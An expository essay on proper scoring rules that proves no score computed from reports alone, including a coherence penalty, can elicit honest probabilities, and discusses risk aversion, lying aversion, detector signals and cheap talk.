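# Why no scoring function of reports alone can elicit honest probabilities

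## Beliefs, reports and scores that use the outcome

A scoring rule is a formula that computes a number from a stated probability and the outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade forecasts, forecasting tournaments use them to rank entrants, and economists use them to find out what people believe. The most useful ones are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her highest expected score only by stating the probability she believes. No formula can have this property if it uses only the forecaster's own statements and no fact about the world.

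Suppose a forecaster is asked whether it will rain tomorrow. Her belief is the probability p that she assigns to rain, which the person scoring her cannot see. She reports a probability r, which may differ from p. The outcome x is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and the scoring rule gives her the score S(r, x). Higher scores are better here, though much of the literature treats scores as penalties and reverses the sign.

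When she chooses r she does not know x, so she can only compare averages. Her expected score weights the two possible payments by her own belief:

E(r, p) = p · S(r, 1) + (1 − p) · S(r, 0)

The report appears inside S, and the belief appears only in the weights. Assume for now that she cares only about this average.

A scorer who uses the outcome has to wait for it, and for many questions the wait is too long. Everyone who forecasts the sea level in 2150 today will be dead by then. A forecast of what would have followed from a policy that nobody adopted can never be scored this way. Artificial intelligence may add another kind of case, because supervisors may be unable to tell whether a model's answers are right if it can answer questions that they can't. Reports are available immediately and in any quantity, and anyone can compare them with one another. A formula that scored reports alone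 would therefore be useful for such questions, but it would have to replace what the outcome does in a rule that works.

### Proper and strictly proper

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true belief, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. In symbols, a proper rule satisfies E(p, p) ≥ E(r, p) for every r and p, and a strictly proper rule allows equality only at r = p. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives these definitions. It is the technical report behind a 2007 journal article that later work relies on heavily.

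A scorer can infer p from r only if the score is strictly proper. The zero-one score is proper, but not strictly. It is 1 if the forecaster gave the larger probability to what actually happened, 0 if she gave it the smaller, and 0.5 if she reported exactly 0.5. If she believes the probability of rain is 0.9, she expects a score of 0.9 from an honest report, but also from a report of 0.51 or 1, since all three give rain the larger probability. Lying never raises her expected score, but she has no reason to report her exact belief.

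### The Brier score and the price of hedging

The simplest strictly proper rule is the quadratic score, usually called the Brier score:

S(r, x) = −(r − x)²

A report of 0.9 loses 0.01 if it rains and 0.81 if it stays dry. Putting the two payments into the formula for the expected score and collecting terms gives

E(r, p) = −p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(p − r)² − p(1 − p)

Only the first term on the right contains the report. It is zero when r = p and negative otherwise, so the honest report is the unique best one. The second term depends on how uncertain she is, which her report does not affect.

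Suppose she believes 0.9 but reports 0.5, perhaps because a middling number feels safer. Reporting a less committed probability than one believes is called hedging. Here it lowers her expected score from −0.09 to −0.25, a loss of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Because the loss grows with the square of the distance between report and belief, small departures from honesty make little difference. Reporting 0.88 instead of 0.9 lowers her expected score by only 0.0004, which may well matter less to her than the effort of working out which of the two she believes.

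The Brier score penalizes a forecaster for reporting 0.5 when she believes something else, not for believing 0.5. If she believes 0.5 and reports it, her expected score is −0.25, the best she can do with that belief. Reporting 0.9 to look knowledgeable would lower it to −0.41. A colleague who honestly holds 0.9 expects a higher score, but the forecaster can close that gap only by learning something, not by changing her report. Suppose a weather chart would move her belief to 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. Either way, her expected score after reading it would be −0.09, so the chart would raise her expected score by 0.16.

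The problem came out of practical meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), of the U.S. Weather Bureau, described forecasters who let the grading system determine their forecasts, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He meant any departure from one's real opinion made for the sake of the score, which is broader than the sense used here. He complained that it is often easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. He wanted a scheme that "should influence the forecaster in no undesirable way", and thought that probability forecasts made one possible.

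Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scores are twice those of the modern two-outcome version. He counted them as penalties, from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong answer. He remarked that a forecaster who thinks that writing only zeros and ones will beat the system "is fooling nobody but himself". In his worked example, a forecaster makes ten forecasts, it rains on three of the ten occasions, and the average penalty is 0.19. Forecasting 0.3 every time, the best possible constant, would have given 0.42, and forecasting 0.2 every time would have given 0.44.

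A strictly proper score draws out forecasters' real opinions, but it doesn't make those opinions accurate. Brier also tabulated 85 rain forecasts by the probability stated. Rain was more frequent where the forecasters had given it a higher probability, but where they had said 80 per cent or more, it rained only half the time. Only the record of actual rain could show that their real opinions were overconfident.

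### Two other scores, one of which fails

The logarithmic score is ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Its expected value, p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r), has derivative p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r) with respect to r. This is positive below r = p and negative above it, so the score is strictly proper too. Gneiting and Raftery trace it to the statistician I. J. Good. *Rational Decisions*, which Good gave as a lecture to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published in 1952 (reprinted as Good, 1992), includes a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates. Good noted its connection with information theory.

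The two strictly proper scores differ in how they treat extreme reports. Under the logarithmic score, someone who believes 0.9 loses about 0.37 in expected score whether she reports 0.5 or exaggerates to 0.999. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration loses her less than 0.01. If she reports 1 under the logarithmic score, her loss is infinite if the day is dry. Both scores are in everyday use. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel also note that two proper scores can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders, even with unlimited data. Propriety therefore determines whether an honest report gets the best expected score, but not which mistakes should count most.

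Many people's first idea for a scoring rule is simpler than either. Pay the forecaster whatever probability she gave to the thing that happened: r if it rains, 1 − r if it does not. This is the linear score, and it is the same as paying 1 minus the absolute error, so it differs from the Brier score only by leaving out the square (and adding a constant). Its expected value is

E(r, p) = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r

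which is a straight line in r. A straight line has no peak in the middle. If p is above one half, the line slopes up and the best report is 1; if p is below one half, the best report is 0; and at exactly one half all reports tie. The lecture slides of the course Introduction to Machine Learning do the same calculation for absolute error as a loss, and use it as their example of a rule that fails to reward honest forecasts.

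The expected scores of someone who believes 0.9 show the difference:

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.13 | −0.44 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | −0.33 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | −0.10 | −∞ | 0.90 |

The first two columns peak at the honest report, while the linear column keeps rising past it. Gneiting and Raftery show the same fault for forecasts of a continuous quantity, such as a temperature. A forecaster whose belief is a standard bell curve raises her expected linear score by reporting a flat, narrow block of probability around the centre, as long as the block extends no more than about 0.83 standard deviations to either side. The linear score therefore rewards her for overstating the probability of the values she thinks most likely.

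Using the outcome is therefore not enough to make a rule proper, and adjusting a proper score can make it improper. Meteorologists often convert a forecaster's average score into a skill score, which measures her improvement over a reference forecast such as the historical frequency of rain for that date. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, however, Murphy found in 1973 that the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

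### Where proper scores come from

One construction produces the Brier score, the logarithmic score and every other proper score, except for some degenerate rules with infinite scores. It is easiest to see on a graph with the belief p on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and an honest forecaster's expected score, G(p) = E(p, p), on the vertical axis. For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which falls from 0 at the left edge to −0.25 in the middle and rises back to 0 at the right. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight chord between any two of its points never passes below it. A curve is strictly convex if every such chord lies above it everywhere between the chord's ends.

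For a fixed report r, E(r, p) is a straight line in the belief p. Its height is S(r, 0) at the left edge, where the forecaster is sure of a dry day, and S(r, 1) at the right edge, where she is sure of rain. The line meets the curve at p = r, where her report is honest. If the rule is proper, the line stays on or below the curve everywhere else, because the curve's height at p is the highest expected score any report can earn under that belief. The line is therefore tangent to the curve at r. The online notes *Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts* give the version for any number of outcomes, with flat planes in place of lines.

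Each report corresponds to one tangent line, and the forecaster's expected score is the height of that line directly above her belief. The highest line at that point is the one that touches the curve there. Any other report lowers her expected score by the vertical distance from the curve down to that report's line. For the Brier score, the line for r = 0.5 is flat at −0.25 and the curve at p = 0.9 is at −0.09, so reporting 0.5 when she believes 0.9 lowers her expected score by 0.16, the same figure as before.

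The argument also runs backwards. Start from any convex curve G, draw its tangents, and read the two payments for report r off the edges of the graph:

S(r, 1) = G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r)

S(r, 0) = G(r) − rG′(r)

Here G′(r) is the slope of the curve at r (or, where the curve has a corner, the slope of any line that touches the corner without crossing the curve). With G(r) = −r(1 − r), these formulas give −(1 − r)² and −r², the Brier score. With G(r) = r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r), they give the logarithmic score. The characterization theorem is that proper scores come from convex functions, and strictly proper scores from strictly convex ones. Waggoner (2021), in *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals*, proves for any finite number of outcomes that strictly convex functions yield only strictly proper rules, and that every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex function. His proof covers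 scores that can fall to minus infinity, such as the logarithmic score.

The graph also explains the two weaker scores. For the zero-one score, G is V-shaped, and all reports on the same side of one half share the same line, so they tie. The linear score fails to elicit honest reports even though its honest curve, p² + (1 − p)², is strictly convex, because its lines are not tangent to that curve. At r = 0.9 the curve has slope 1.6 and the line for that report has slope 0.8, so the line cuts through the curve. The honest scores must form a convex curve, and the payment lines must also be tangent to it.

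The theorem took about fifty years to reach its general form. Waghmare and Ziegel credit John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, with the first clear statement of propriety, in 1956, and with a characterization for any finite set of outcomes. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) said that there was "less than meets the eye" in this work, and recalled that Claude Shannon had put the 1956 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy*. The term "proper" apparently came from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Leonard Savage made scoring rules part of the foundations of subjective probability in 1971, in a treatment he called "figurative". Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's result rigorous and extended the theorem to general outcome spaces, which include temperatures and amounts of rainfall.

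### Where the belief enters

In all of this the belief does its work through a single quantity. Hold the report fixed and raise the belief p a little. The expected score changes at the rate

S(r, 1) − S(r, 0)

which is the gap between the payment for rain and the payment for no rain. On the graph it is the slope of the line for report r, and Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in an earlier *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, show that under a proper rule this gap is also a slope of G at r. For the Brier score it works out to 2r − 1. A forecaster who has reported 0.9 has a stake of 0.8 in its raining, while one who has reported 0.5 gets −0.25 in any weather and has no stake at all.

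Under a strictly proper rule, the stake grows with the report, so different reports suit different beliefs. Raising the reported probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.9 under the Brier score is a bet. The forecaster gains 0.24 if it rains and loses 0.56 if it does not. The bet is favourable only to someone whose belief is above 0.7, so a forecaster who believes 0.9 should take it and one who believes 0.6 should refuse. Their choices therefore reveal something about their beliefs.

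Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that one can break up a scoring rule in this way into small yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold. A town deciding whether to salt its roads faces such a decision, and its threshold depends on the cost of salt relative to the cost of accidents. The Brier score gives all thresholds from 0 to 1 equal weight. The logarithmic score gives the threshold q a weight of 1/(q(1 − q)). This weight grows without limit towards 0 and 1, which is why the score penalises an unwarranted 0.999 so heavily. Strict propriety requires some weight in every interval of thresholds, however small, since otherwise two nearby beliefs could have exactly the same best reports.

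All these bets work only if the payment for rain differs from the payment for no rain. If the two were equal for every report, all the lines on the graph would be level, and a change of belief would not affect the expected payment for any report. The same is true of any score computed from the reports alone.

### Coherence

Before the outcome is known, a scorer can check whether a set of reports is coherent, meaning that some probability distribution produces all of them at once. Suppose a forecaster reports one probability for rain tomorrow and another for no rain. Exactly one of these will happen, so the two probabilities must add up to 1. Reports of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent, but reports of 0.9 and 0.3 are not, because they add up to 1.2. The same definition applies to larger sets of connected questions, such as rain on Monday, rain on Tuesday, and rain on both.

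Coherence is a relation among the reports. Someone who believes an event has probability 0.9 can report 0.9 and 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.2 and 0.8 for the event and its complement, and every one of these pairs is coherent. Brier required each forecast's probabilities to sum to one before he scored anything, then used the observed weather to separate good forecasts from bad ones. Gneiting and Raftery similarly distinguish sharpness from calibration. Sharpness is how concentrated the stated probabilities are, and anyone can measure it from the forecasts alone. Calibration is the agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens, for instance rain on about nine in ten of the days that got a 0.9, so measuring it requires a record of whether it rained.

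## The proof that reports alone are not enough

Write c(r) for a score computed from the forecaster's report alone, and call it report-only. A bonus for sharp forecasts is one example, and a penalty for probabilities that fail to add up to 1 is another. No report-only score is strictly proper. The proof needs four premises:

1. The forecaster makes whichever report has the highest expected score.
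2. The score depends only on the report, so that S(r, 1) = S(r, 0) = c(r).
3. She can make any report, whatever she believes.
4. There are at least two different beliefs she might hold.

Putting premise 2 into the formula for the expected score gives

E(r, p) = p · c(r) + (1 − p) · c(r) = c(r)

Her expected score, c(r), does not depend on her belief p. Suppose her belief could be either 0.2 or 0.9. If the score were strictly proper, 0.2 would be her only best report under the first belief and 0.9 her only best report under the second. But the ranking of reports by c(r) is the same under both beliefs, and she is free to make the top-ranked report in either case, so her best reports are also the same. The score is therefore not strictly proper.

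With more than two outcomes, the weights still add up to 1, so the belief cancels in the same way. The report r can be a single number, a list of a thousand probabilities, or an essay explaining them. If the scorer cross-examines the forecaster and chooses each question based on her earlier answers, then r is her whole plan for answering. Two people with opposite beliefs can follow the same plan and get the same score.

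The private information need not be a probability either. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) gives a model that covers both scoring rules and auctions. An agent has a type t that only she knows, reports a type t′, and receives a score A(t′, t). In a scoring rule the type is her belief, and in an auction it is what the goods are worth to her. A report-only score is one where A does not depend on t, and the argument above applies to it unchanged.

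### One best report, several, or none

Report-only scores differ in which reports they favour, but each favours the same ones under every belief.

| Score c(r) | Best reports under every belief | Beliefs for which honesty is a best report |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 |
| −(r − 0.3)² | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| (r − 0.5)² | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| r if r is below 1, and 0 if r = 1 | none | none |
| 7 | all | all |

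The second score is the Brier score with the outcome replaced by the fixed number 0.3. Every forecaster will report 0.3, which is honest only for those who believe the probability is 0.3.

In the fourth row the forecaster has no best report. A report of 0.99 earns 0.99, and she can always earn more by moving closer to 1, but a report of exactly 1 earns 0. This still doesn't make her honest, because if she settles for a score within 0.01 of 1, she reports at least 0.99 but less than 1, whatever she believes. The case arises only because the score jumps at 1. A continuous score on the probabilities from 0 to 1 always has a highest value, and so does any score if the forecaster must report in whole percentages.

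A score that depends only on the report also gives a forecaster no reason to gather information. Her highest possible score is the same before and after she reads a weather chart, so if reading it takes any effort or money, she is better off not reading it.

### Only a constant score is proper

A report-only score c can still be proper in the weaker sense, which allows ties, but only if it is constant. If c is proper, a forecaster who believes p must not gain by reporting r, so c(p) ≥ c(r). Swapping p and r gives c(r) ≥ c(p), so c(p) = c(r) for any two probabilities p and r.

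*When Are Scoring Rules Proper?*, a paper about survival models (2022), uses a constant score as its trivial example, a loss of 42 for every prediction and outcome. All reports do equally well under such a score, so honest reports are among the best. Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston (2010), in *Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions*, use the game theory term "cheap talk" for a report that has no effect on the expert's utility. Pruss (2021), in *Strict propriety of credential scoring rules*, proves that a continuous proper rule is strictly proper if and only if any two different forecasts get different scores in at least one outcome. A score that depends only on the report can't be strictly proper, because properness makes all its values equal and strict properness requires them to differ.

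A scoring function of reports alone can do slightly more if the scorer already knows something about the forecaster's belief. Suppose she is certain that the belief is either 0.2 or 0.7. She can then give a score of 1 to either of those reports and 0 to any other, and this rule is proper for those two beliefs. It deters the forecaster from reporting any other number, but it can't get the forecaster to choose the true one of the two.

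A second proof uses the tangents to G, the curve of honest expected scores. By Gneiting and Raftery's theorem, a rule is strictly proper only if G is strictly convex. Under a proper report-only score, every tangent to G is horizontal because the stake is always zero. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so the tangent at r gives G(q) ≥ G(r) for every q, the tangent at q gives G(r) ≥ G(q), and G must be flat. A report-only score can therefore be proper, but only if c(r) = G(r) is constant, and it can't be strictly proper because a flat curve isn't strictly convex.

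### Coins and coarser questions

Randomizing the scoring formula doesn't get around the proof. Suppose the scorer tosses a coin and uses one formula, c₁, if it lands heads and another, c₂, if it lands tails. The forecaster's expected score is then ½c₁(r) + ½c₂(r), which is still a function of r alone. The same is true of random spot checks, where she doesn't know which of her answers the scorer will compare, once she averages over the possible checks.

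This argument assumes the coin is independent of the weather. If the scorer replaced the coin with a barometer, a forecaster who expected rain would also expect a low reading, and her belief would affect her expected score again. But a barometer reading is evidence about the world, so the score would no longer be report-only.

Randomization can help elicit probabilities when the scorer can observe the outcome. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe a 2011 result by Nicolas Lambert about forecasters whose attitude to risk the scorer doesn't know. With non-random payments that depend on the outcome, the scorer can generally learn only whether an event is more likely than not. If he randomizes over fixed money prizes, he can learn the exact probability, but the forecaster's chance of a prize still has to depend on the outcome.

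Asking for less information does not help either. Suppose the scorer asks only whether p exceeds one half, and pays a for "yes" and b for "no". If a is larger, every forecaster answers yes. If b is larger, every forecaster answers no. If they are equal, both answers pay the same, so no forecaster has a reason to prefer the honest one.

Frongillo and Kash treat such questions in general. Their example is someone who wants to know whether to carry an umbrella and doesn't need the whole distribution of tomorrow's rainfall. In their theorem, the curve G has to be straight across any set of beliefs that share a best answer. The zero-one score can elicit which outcome is likelier because its V-shaped curve has one straight piece for each answer. Under a proper report-only score, the curve is a single level line with no corner where the best answer could change, so the score gives people with different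 beliefs no reason to give different answers to any question, however coarse.

### Forecasters who are honest when nothing is at stake

Many people would tell the truth under a constant score, a disposition economists call partial honesty. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021), a paper on collective choice, defines a "partially honest" agent as one who strictly prefers the truthful message whenever it does not leave her worse off. It shows that even one such person in a group can greatly widen the range of decision rules that a designer can implement. *Direct Implementation with Evidence* (2021), on a related problem, describes a literature that assumes such preferences.

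A partially honest forecaster doesn't violate any of the four premises. She still makes a report with the highest expected score, and uses honesty only to choose among ties. The constant score is still not strictly proper, because a false report earns as much as a true one. She reports truthfully because of her own disposition, and would do so for a fee of 7, a fee of 700 or no fee. The flat fee just gives her no reason to lie. If the scorer instead paid a cent more for 0.9 than for any other number, she would report 0.9.

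Experiments suggest that flat fees work tolerably well. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, had subjects estimate how much of each of twenty wheels of fortune was blue. Subjects could ask for up to twenty draws from each wheel, which took time and so gave a measure of effort. One group earned a flat fee, and the other was paid by a quadratic rule like the Brier score. The experiment found no significant difference between the groups in effort or in the quality of their estimates. That is only weak evidence that there is no difference, but *Online Belief Elicitation Methods* (2021) also found that, when people had been given the probabilities, a flat fee did as well on average as two incentive-compatible methods and was the quickest of the three. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced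 Beliefs Online*, similarly report that the incentive-compatible methods demand much more mental effort than simply asking.

Nobody in these experiments had much reason to misreport, but an analyst whose client wants good news does, and a flat fee gives her no opposing incentive to be honest.

### Risk aversion

Premise 1 is that the forecaster maximizes her average score, but real people often dislike risk, which matters a good deal for scores that use the outcome. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and is paid 100 times (1 minus the squared error). An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way, and she prefers it if she is risk averse enough.

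She can usually do better still by moving her report only part of the way to 0.5. *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion* (Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, 2012) shows that, under a broad class of strictly proper rules for two outcomes, a risk-averse forecaster whose belief is between 0.5 and 1 reports a number strictly between 0.5 and that belief. The more risk averse she is, the closer her report is to 0.5. For example, if the analyst's utility is the square root of her payment, her best report is about 0.69. Under a logarithmic rule, a moderately risk-averse forecaster who believes 0.9 might report 0.75.

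These reports are dishonest, but they still rise with the belief. A scorer who knows how risk averse she is can work backwards from 0.75 to 0.9, or he can adjust the payments in advance. Fang and colleagues note that if h is a strictly proper rule for someone who maximizes expected money, and u is an invertible utility function, then paying u⁻¹(h) makes the rule strictly proper for someone with utility u. (The payments have to stay within the range that u can produce.)

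Neither remedy helps with a report-only score. A risk-averse forecaster's expected utility from report r is u(c(r)), which does not depend on her belief p. If u is increasing, her best reports are the ones that maximize c. If the scorer pays u⁻¹(c(r)) instead, the payment still depends only on the report. The conclusion also holds for much more unusual preferences, because each report brings the same payment whatever she believes, or the same lottery over payments if the scorer randomizes. However she ranks these lotteries, she has no reason to rank them differently when she believes the probability is 0.2 than when she believes it is 0.9, as long as money is worth the same to her in either outcome.

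Liu and Saona also find that, leaving aside reports of complete certainty, only two kinds of outcome-based rule are proper for their whole family of risk-averse forecasters at once. One kind ignores the report, and the other pays a fixed higher amount if the outcome the forecaster called likelier happens and a fixed lower amount otherwise. With the second kind, a scorer who knows the outcome but not the forecaster's attitude to risk can still learn whether her probability is above or below one half. No score based on reports alone can elicit that much, even from a forecaster the scorer understands perfectly.

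Risk aversion may matter less in practice than the theory suggests. In another experiment, Sonnemans and Offerman used people's choices among gambles to reconstruct the beliefs behind their reports. The reconstructed belief was within five percentage points of the report in 79 per cent of decisions, though this figure comes from only 18 people.

The proof needs the condition that money be worth the same in either outcome. Suppose the scorer lets the forecaster choose her payment, an umbrella or a sun hat. She will take the umbrella only if she thinks rain is likely enough, and he never has to check the weather. Premise 2 fails here because what she receives depends only on her choice, but its value to her also depends on the weather. *Obtaining Costly Unverifiable Valuations from a Single Agent* (2018) uses the same idea to elicit the value of an object. It concedes that getting the truth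 from a single agent with unverifiable information "seems impossible" at first glance. It proposes selling the agent the object with a small probability, so that a false valuation may lead to a bad purchase. The umbrella works because the forecaster will be out in tomorrow's weather herself. It is hard to think of a payment that would similarly reveal her beliefs about the sea level in 2150.

### When lying is costly

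Some people will give up money to be honest, rather than just choosing honesty when scores are tied. Premise 1 fails for such a forecaster because she maximizes her score minus her aversion to lying. That aversion depends on the gap between her report and her belief, so the quantity she maximizes again depends on her belief.

Suppose a forecaster who believes p and reports r receives the score c(r) = r, and lying lowers her payoff by 5(r − p)². Her best report is p + 0.1, or 1 if she believes more than 0.9. If she believes 0.6, for example, she reports 0.7. A scorer who knows this penalty can subtract the 0.1 to recover her belief, unless she reports 1, which she does for any belief of 0.9 or more. With a constant score, she would have reported 0.6 in the first place. So even here, no score based on reports alone can do more for honesty than a constant score does.

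Economists have run this experiment many times, with die rolls or coin tosses in place of beliefs. A subject makes a random draw in private, states a result, and is paid in proportion to it. Anyone who cares only about money should claim the highest result. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 subjects in 47 countries, and found that people gave up on average about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a top payment of one dollar, the average subject took home 62 cents. Raising the stakes 500-fold, or repeating the decision up to 50 times, didn't change the pattern much.

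People may do this because they want to look honest. But if an audience sees only the report, it must give the same credit to everyone who makes that report, whether or not it is true. Such a reputation is itself a report-only score, and if people cared about nothing else, the proof would apply to them. Abeler and colleagues reject models of this kind on similar grounds. The models often predict that everybody will give the same report, which never happened in the 90 studies. After further experiments with more than 1,600 subjects, two models remained. Both combine a wish to be seen as honest with a wish to be honest, and only the second wish depends on whether the report is true.

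It isn't clear how far this carries over to probabilities. A subject who rolls a two and claims a six knows she has lied, but a forecaster who says 0.75 when 0.7 would have been closer to her belief may not think of it as a lie or be sure that it was one. Even people who would never lie about a die roll could then feel almost no reluctance to misreport a probability slightly.

### Evidence the forecaster does not choose

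The scorer may be able to observe something besides the report. People may hesitate longer over questions they are unsure about, and a language model's internal activations may differ according to what it represents as true. Suppose a detector classifies the forecaster's belief as above or below one half, and is right 60 per cent of the time whichever side the belief is on and whatever she reports. The scorer asks her which side her belief is on and gives her 1 point if her answer matches the detector's, and 0 otherwise. She expects 0.6 points if she answers truthfully and 0.4 if she lies. Premise 2 fails because the score depends on the detector's reading as well as the report, and her belief affects the probability of each reading.

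Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, built something close to this with a brain scanner. They wanted to share the cost of a public good when people gain by understating what it is worth to them. Economists had proved that no set of rules can meet four standard requirements at once, including efficiency and an incentive to tell the truth. The researchers point out that this proof assumes the rules can use only what people choose to report. They assigned each subject a high or low value for an imaginary public good and scanned her brain as she saw the value. A program then used the scan to guess which value she had been assigned. Subjects whose reports disagreed with the program's guess paid a higher tax.

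The researchers calculated that telling the truth was in everyone's interest if the program was right more than 55 per cent of the time. They told the ten subjects that it had been right 60 per cent of the time in an earlier experiment, and the subjects reported their true values almost every time. The group gained 93 per cent of what it could have gained if everyone's values had been known, compared with 23 per cent under the best possible rules without a scanner. The program's actual accuracy this time was 56 per cent, with a standard error of 4 points, so it may have been barely good enough. This didn't affect the subjects' reports, which depended on how accurate they believed the program to be. Krajbich proved more generally in his doctoral thesis that any informative signal of value, whether or not it comes from a scanner, can overcome classic impossibility results of this kind.

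The signal has to be outside the forecaster's control. If quick answers score higher and she can answer quickly at will, her response time is just another part of her report, and premise 2 holds again. The same would be true of a model's activations if the model could learn to produce activations that score well.

She doesn't choose other people's reports either. The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* covers schemes that pay each respondent according to what others say, and these also give up premise 2. How much a scorer can elicit with any such evidence depends on how well the evidence separates one belief from another.

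Premise 3 can also fail when writing the report takes knowledge that not everyone has. For example, a scorer who can check proofs can reward a correct proof of a theorem using only what is on the page, because someone without the knowledge couldn't have produced it. This doesn't work for a bare probability, since anyone can write down 0.9. Premise 4 fails only if the forecaster could hold just one belief, in which case the scorer already knows it and has no reason to ask.

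### Reports can still carry information

The proof shows that no score based on reports alone gives the forecaster a reason to prefer the honest report. Her reports can still be very informative. The subjects with the wheels of fortune gave good estimates for a flat fee. In the die-roll experiments, a high report was evidence of a high roll even though people had an incentive to lie. A forecaster who hasn't worked out which report scores highest, or a language model not yet fully trained to maximize its score, may also report something close to what it believes.

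Informative reports can even come from someone who is entirely selfish and strategic. In *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) imagine a think tank advising a lawmaker on two reforms. One reform is good and the other is bad. Each is equally likely to be the good one, and only the think tank knows which is. The think tank doesn't care which is good. It gets a payoff of 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first and 0 if he passes neither. He will pass a reform only if he is at least three-quarters sure that it is good, and at exactly three-quarters he is indifferent between passing it and doing nothing.

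The think tank would like to recommend the second reform every time, but then the lawmaker would learn nothing and pass neither. In one equilibrium, it recommends the second reform whenever that one is good, and one time in three when the first is good. When it recommends the first reform, it is always right, so the lawmaker passes that reform and the think tank gets 1. When it recommends the second, it is right three-quarters of the time. The lawmaker is then indifferent between passing the second reform and passing neither, and he passes it half the time, so the think tank gets ½ × 2 = 1 on average. Since it gets the same from either recommendation, it has nothing to gain by departing from this pattern, and the lawmaker ends up much better informed than he was at the start.

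So the lawmaker has, in effect, given the think tank a constant score. The think tank has no reason to lie or to stick to the informative pattern, because it would earn just as much by ignoring the facts and picking its message at random. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) proves in general that if the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts, some strategy that ignores the facts always does as well as an informative one, so the informative one is never strictly best.

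Barton also shows that such an arrangement is easily upset. If the sender has slight private preferences that the receiver can't observe and that are unrelated to the facts, those preferences break the ties, and the receiver generically learns nothing about which reform is good. If the sender instead has a slight aversion to lying, her payoff does depend on the facts, and some communication can survive. This works for a wide class of equilibria when there are two possible states of the world, but it sometimes fails when there are more, because the equilibria usually require the sender to blur the truth, and someone who dislikes lying may be unwilling to do that.

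## What a coherence loss rewards

A coherence loss is a penalty that is zero if a forecaster's reports are coherent and positive if they are not. The penalty depends only on her reports, so by the proof above, the same reports minimise it whatever she believes. All coherent reports receive zero penalty, including her honest belief, the uniform assignment (which gives every possibility the same probability) and complete confidence in something false.

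### The shape of the coherent reports

Suppose the forecaster reports one probability for rain tomorrow and another for no rain. The pair is a point in a square, with the report for rain on the horizontal axis and the report for no rain on the vertical axis. The correct answer is the corner (1, 0) if it rains and the corner (0, 1) if it stays dry. Coherent reports add up to 1, so they lie on the straight line between these two corners. The pair (0.8, 0.3) is off the line because it adds up to 1.1.

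The same construction works for any finite list of events. Each possible world gives a list of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every event that happens in it. The coherent reports are exactly the weighted averages of these lists, where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) credits this result to Bruno de Finetti. Under any probability distribution over the worlds, an event's probability is the total weight of the worlds in which it happens, which equals the average of the event's ones and zeros under the same weights. Conversely, any such set of weights is a probability distribution.

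If the three questions are whether it will rain on Monday, on Tuesday, and on both days, there are four possible worlds: (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The coherent reports fill the tetrahedron with these corners, which takes up one sixth of the cube of all possible reports. Each face corresponds to a law of probability. The probability of rain on both days can't be negative, can't exceed the probability for Monday or the probability for Tuesday, and can't be less than the sum of those two probabilities minus 1.

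The corners are coherent. Someone who reports 0 for rain and 1 for no rain obeys every law of probability, even if she can see that it is raining.

### Distance and guaranteed profit

The most direct coherence loss is the squared distance from the reports to the nearest coherent point. If a forecaster reports a for rain and b for no rain, the loss is (a + b − 1)²/2.

Another loss comes from betting. If her probability for rain is 0.8, she should regard 80 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and if her probability for no rain is 0.3, she should regard 30 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1, so she loses 10 cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets with a guaranteed loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that de Finetti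 used the word "coherent" for degrees of belief that nobody can exploit in this way.

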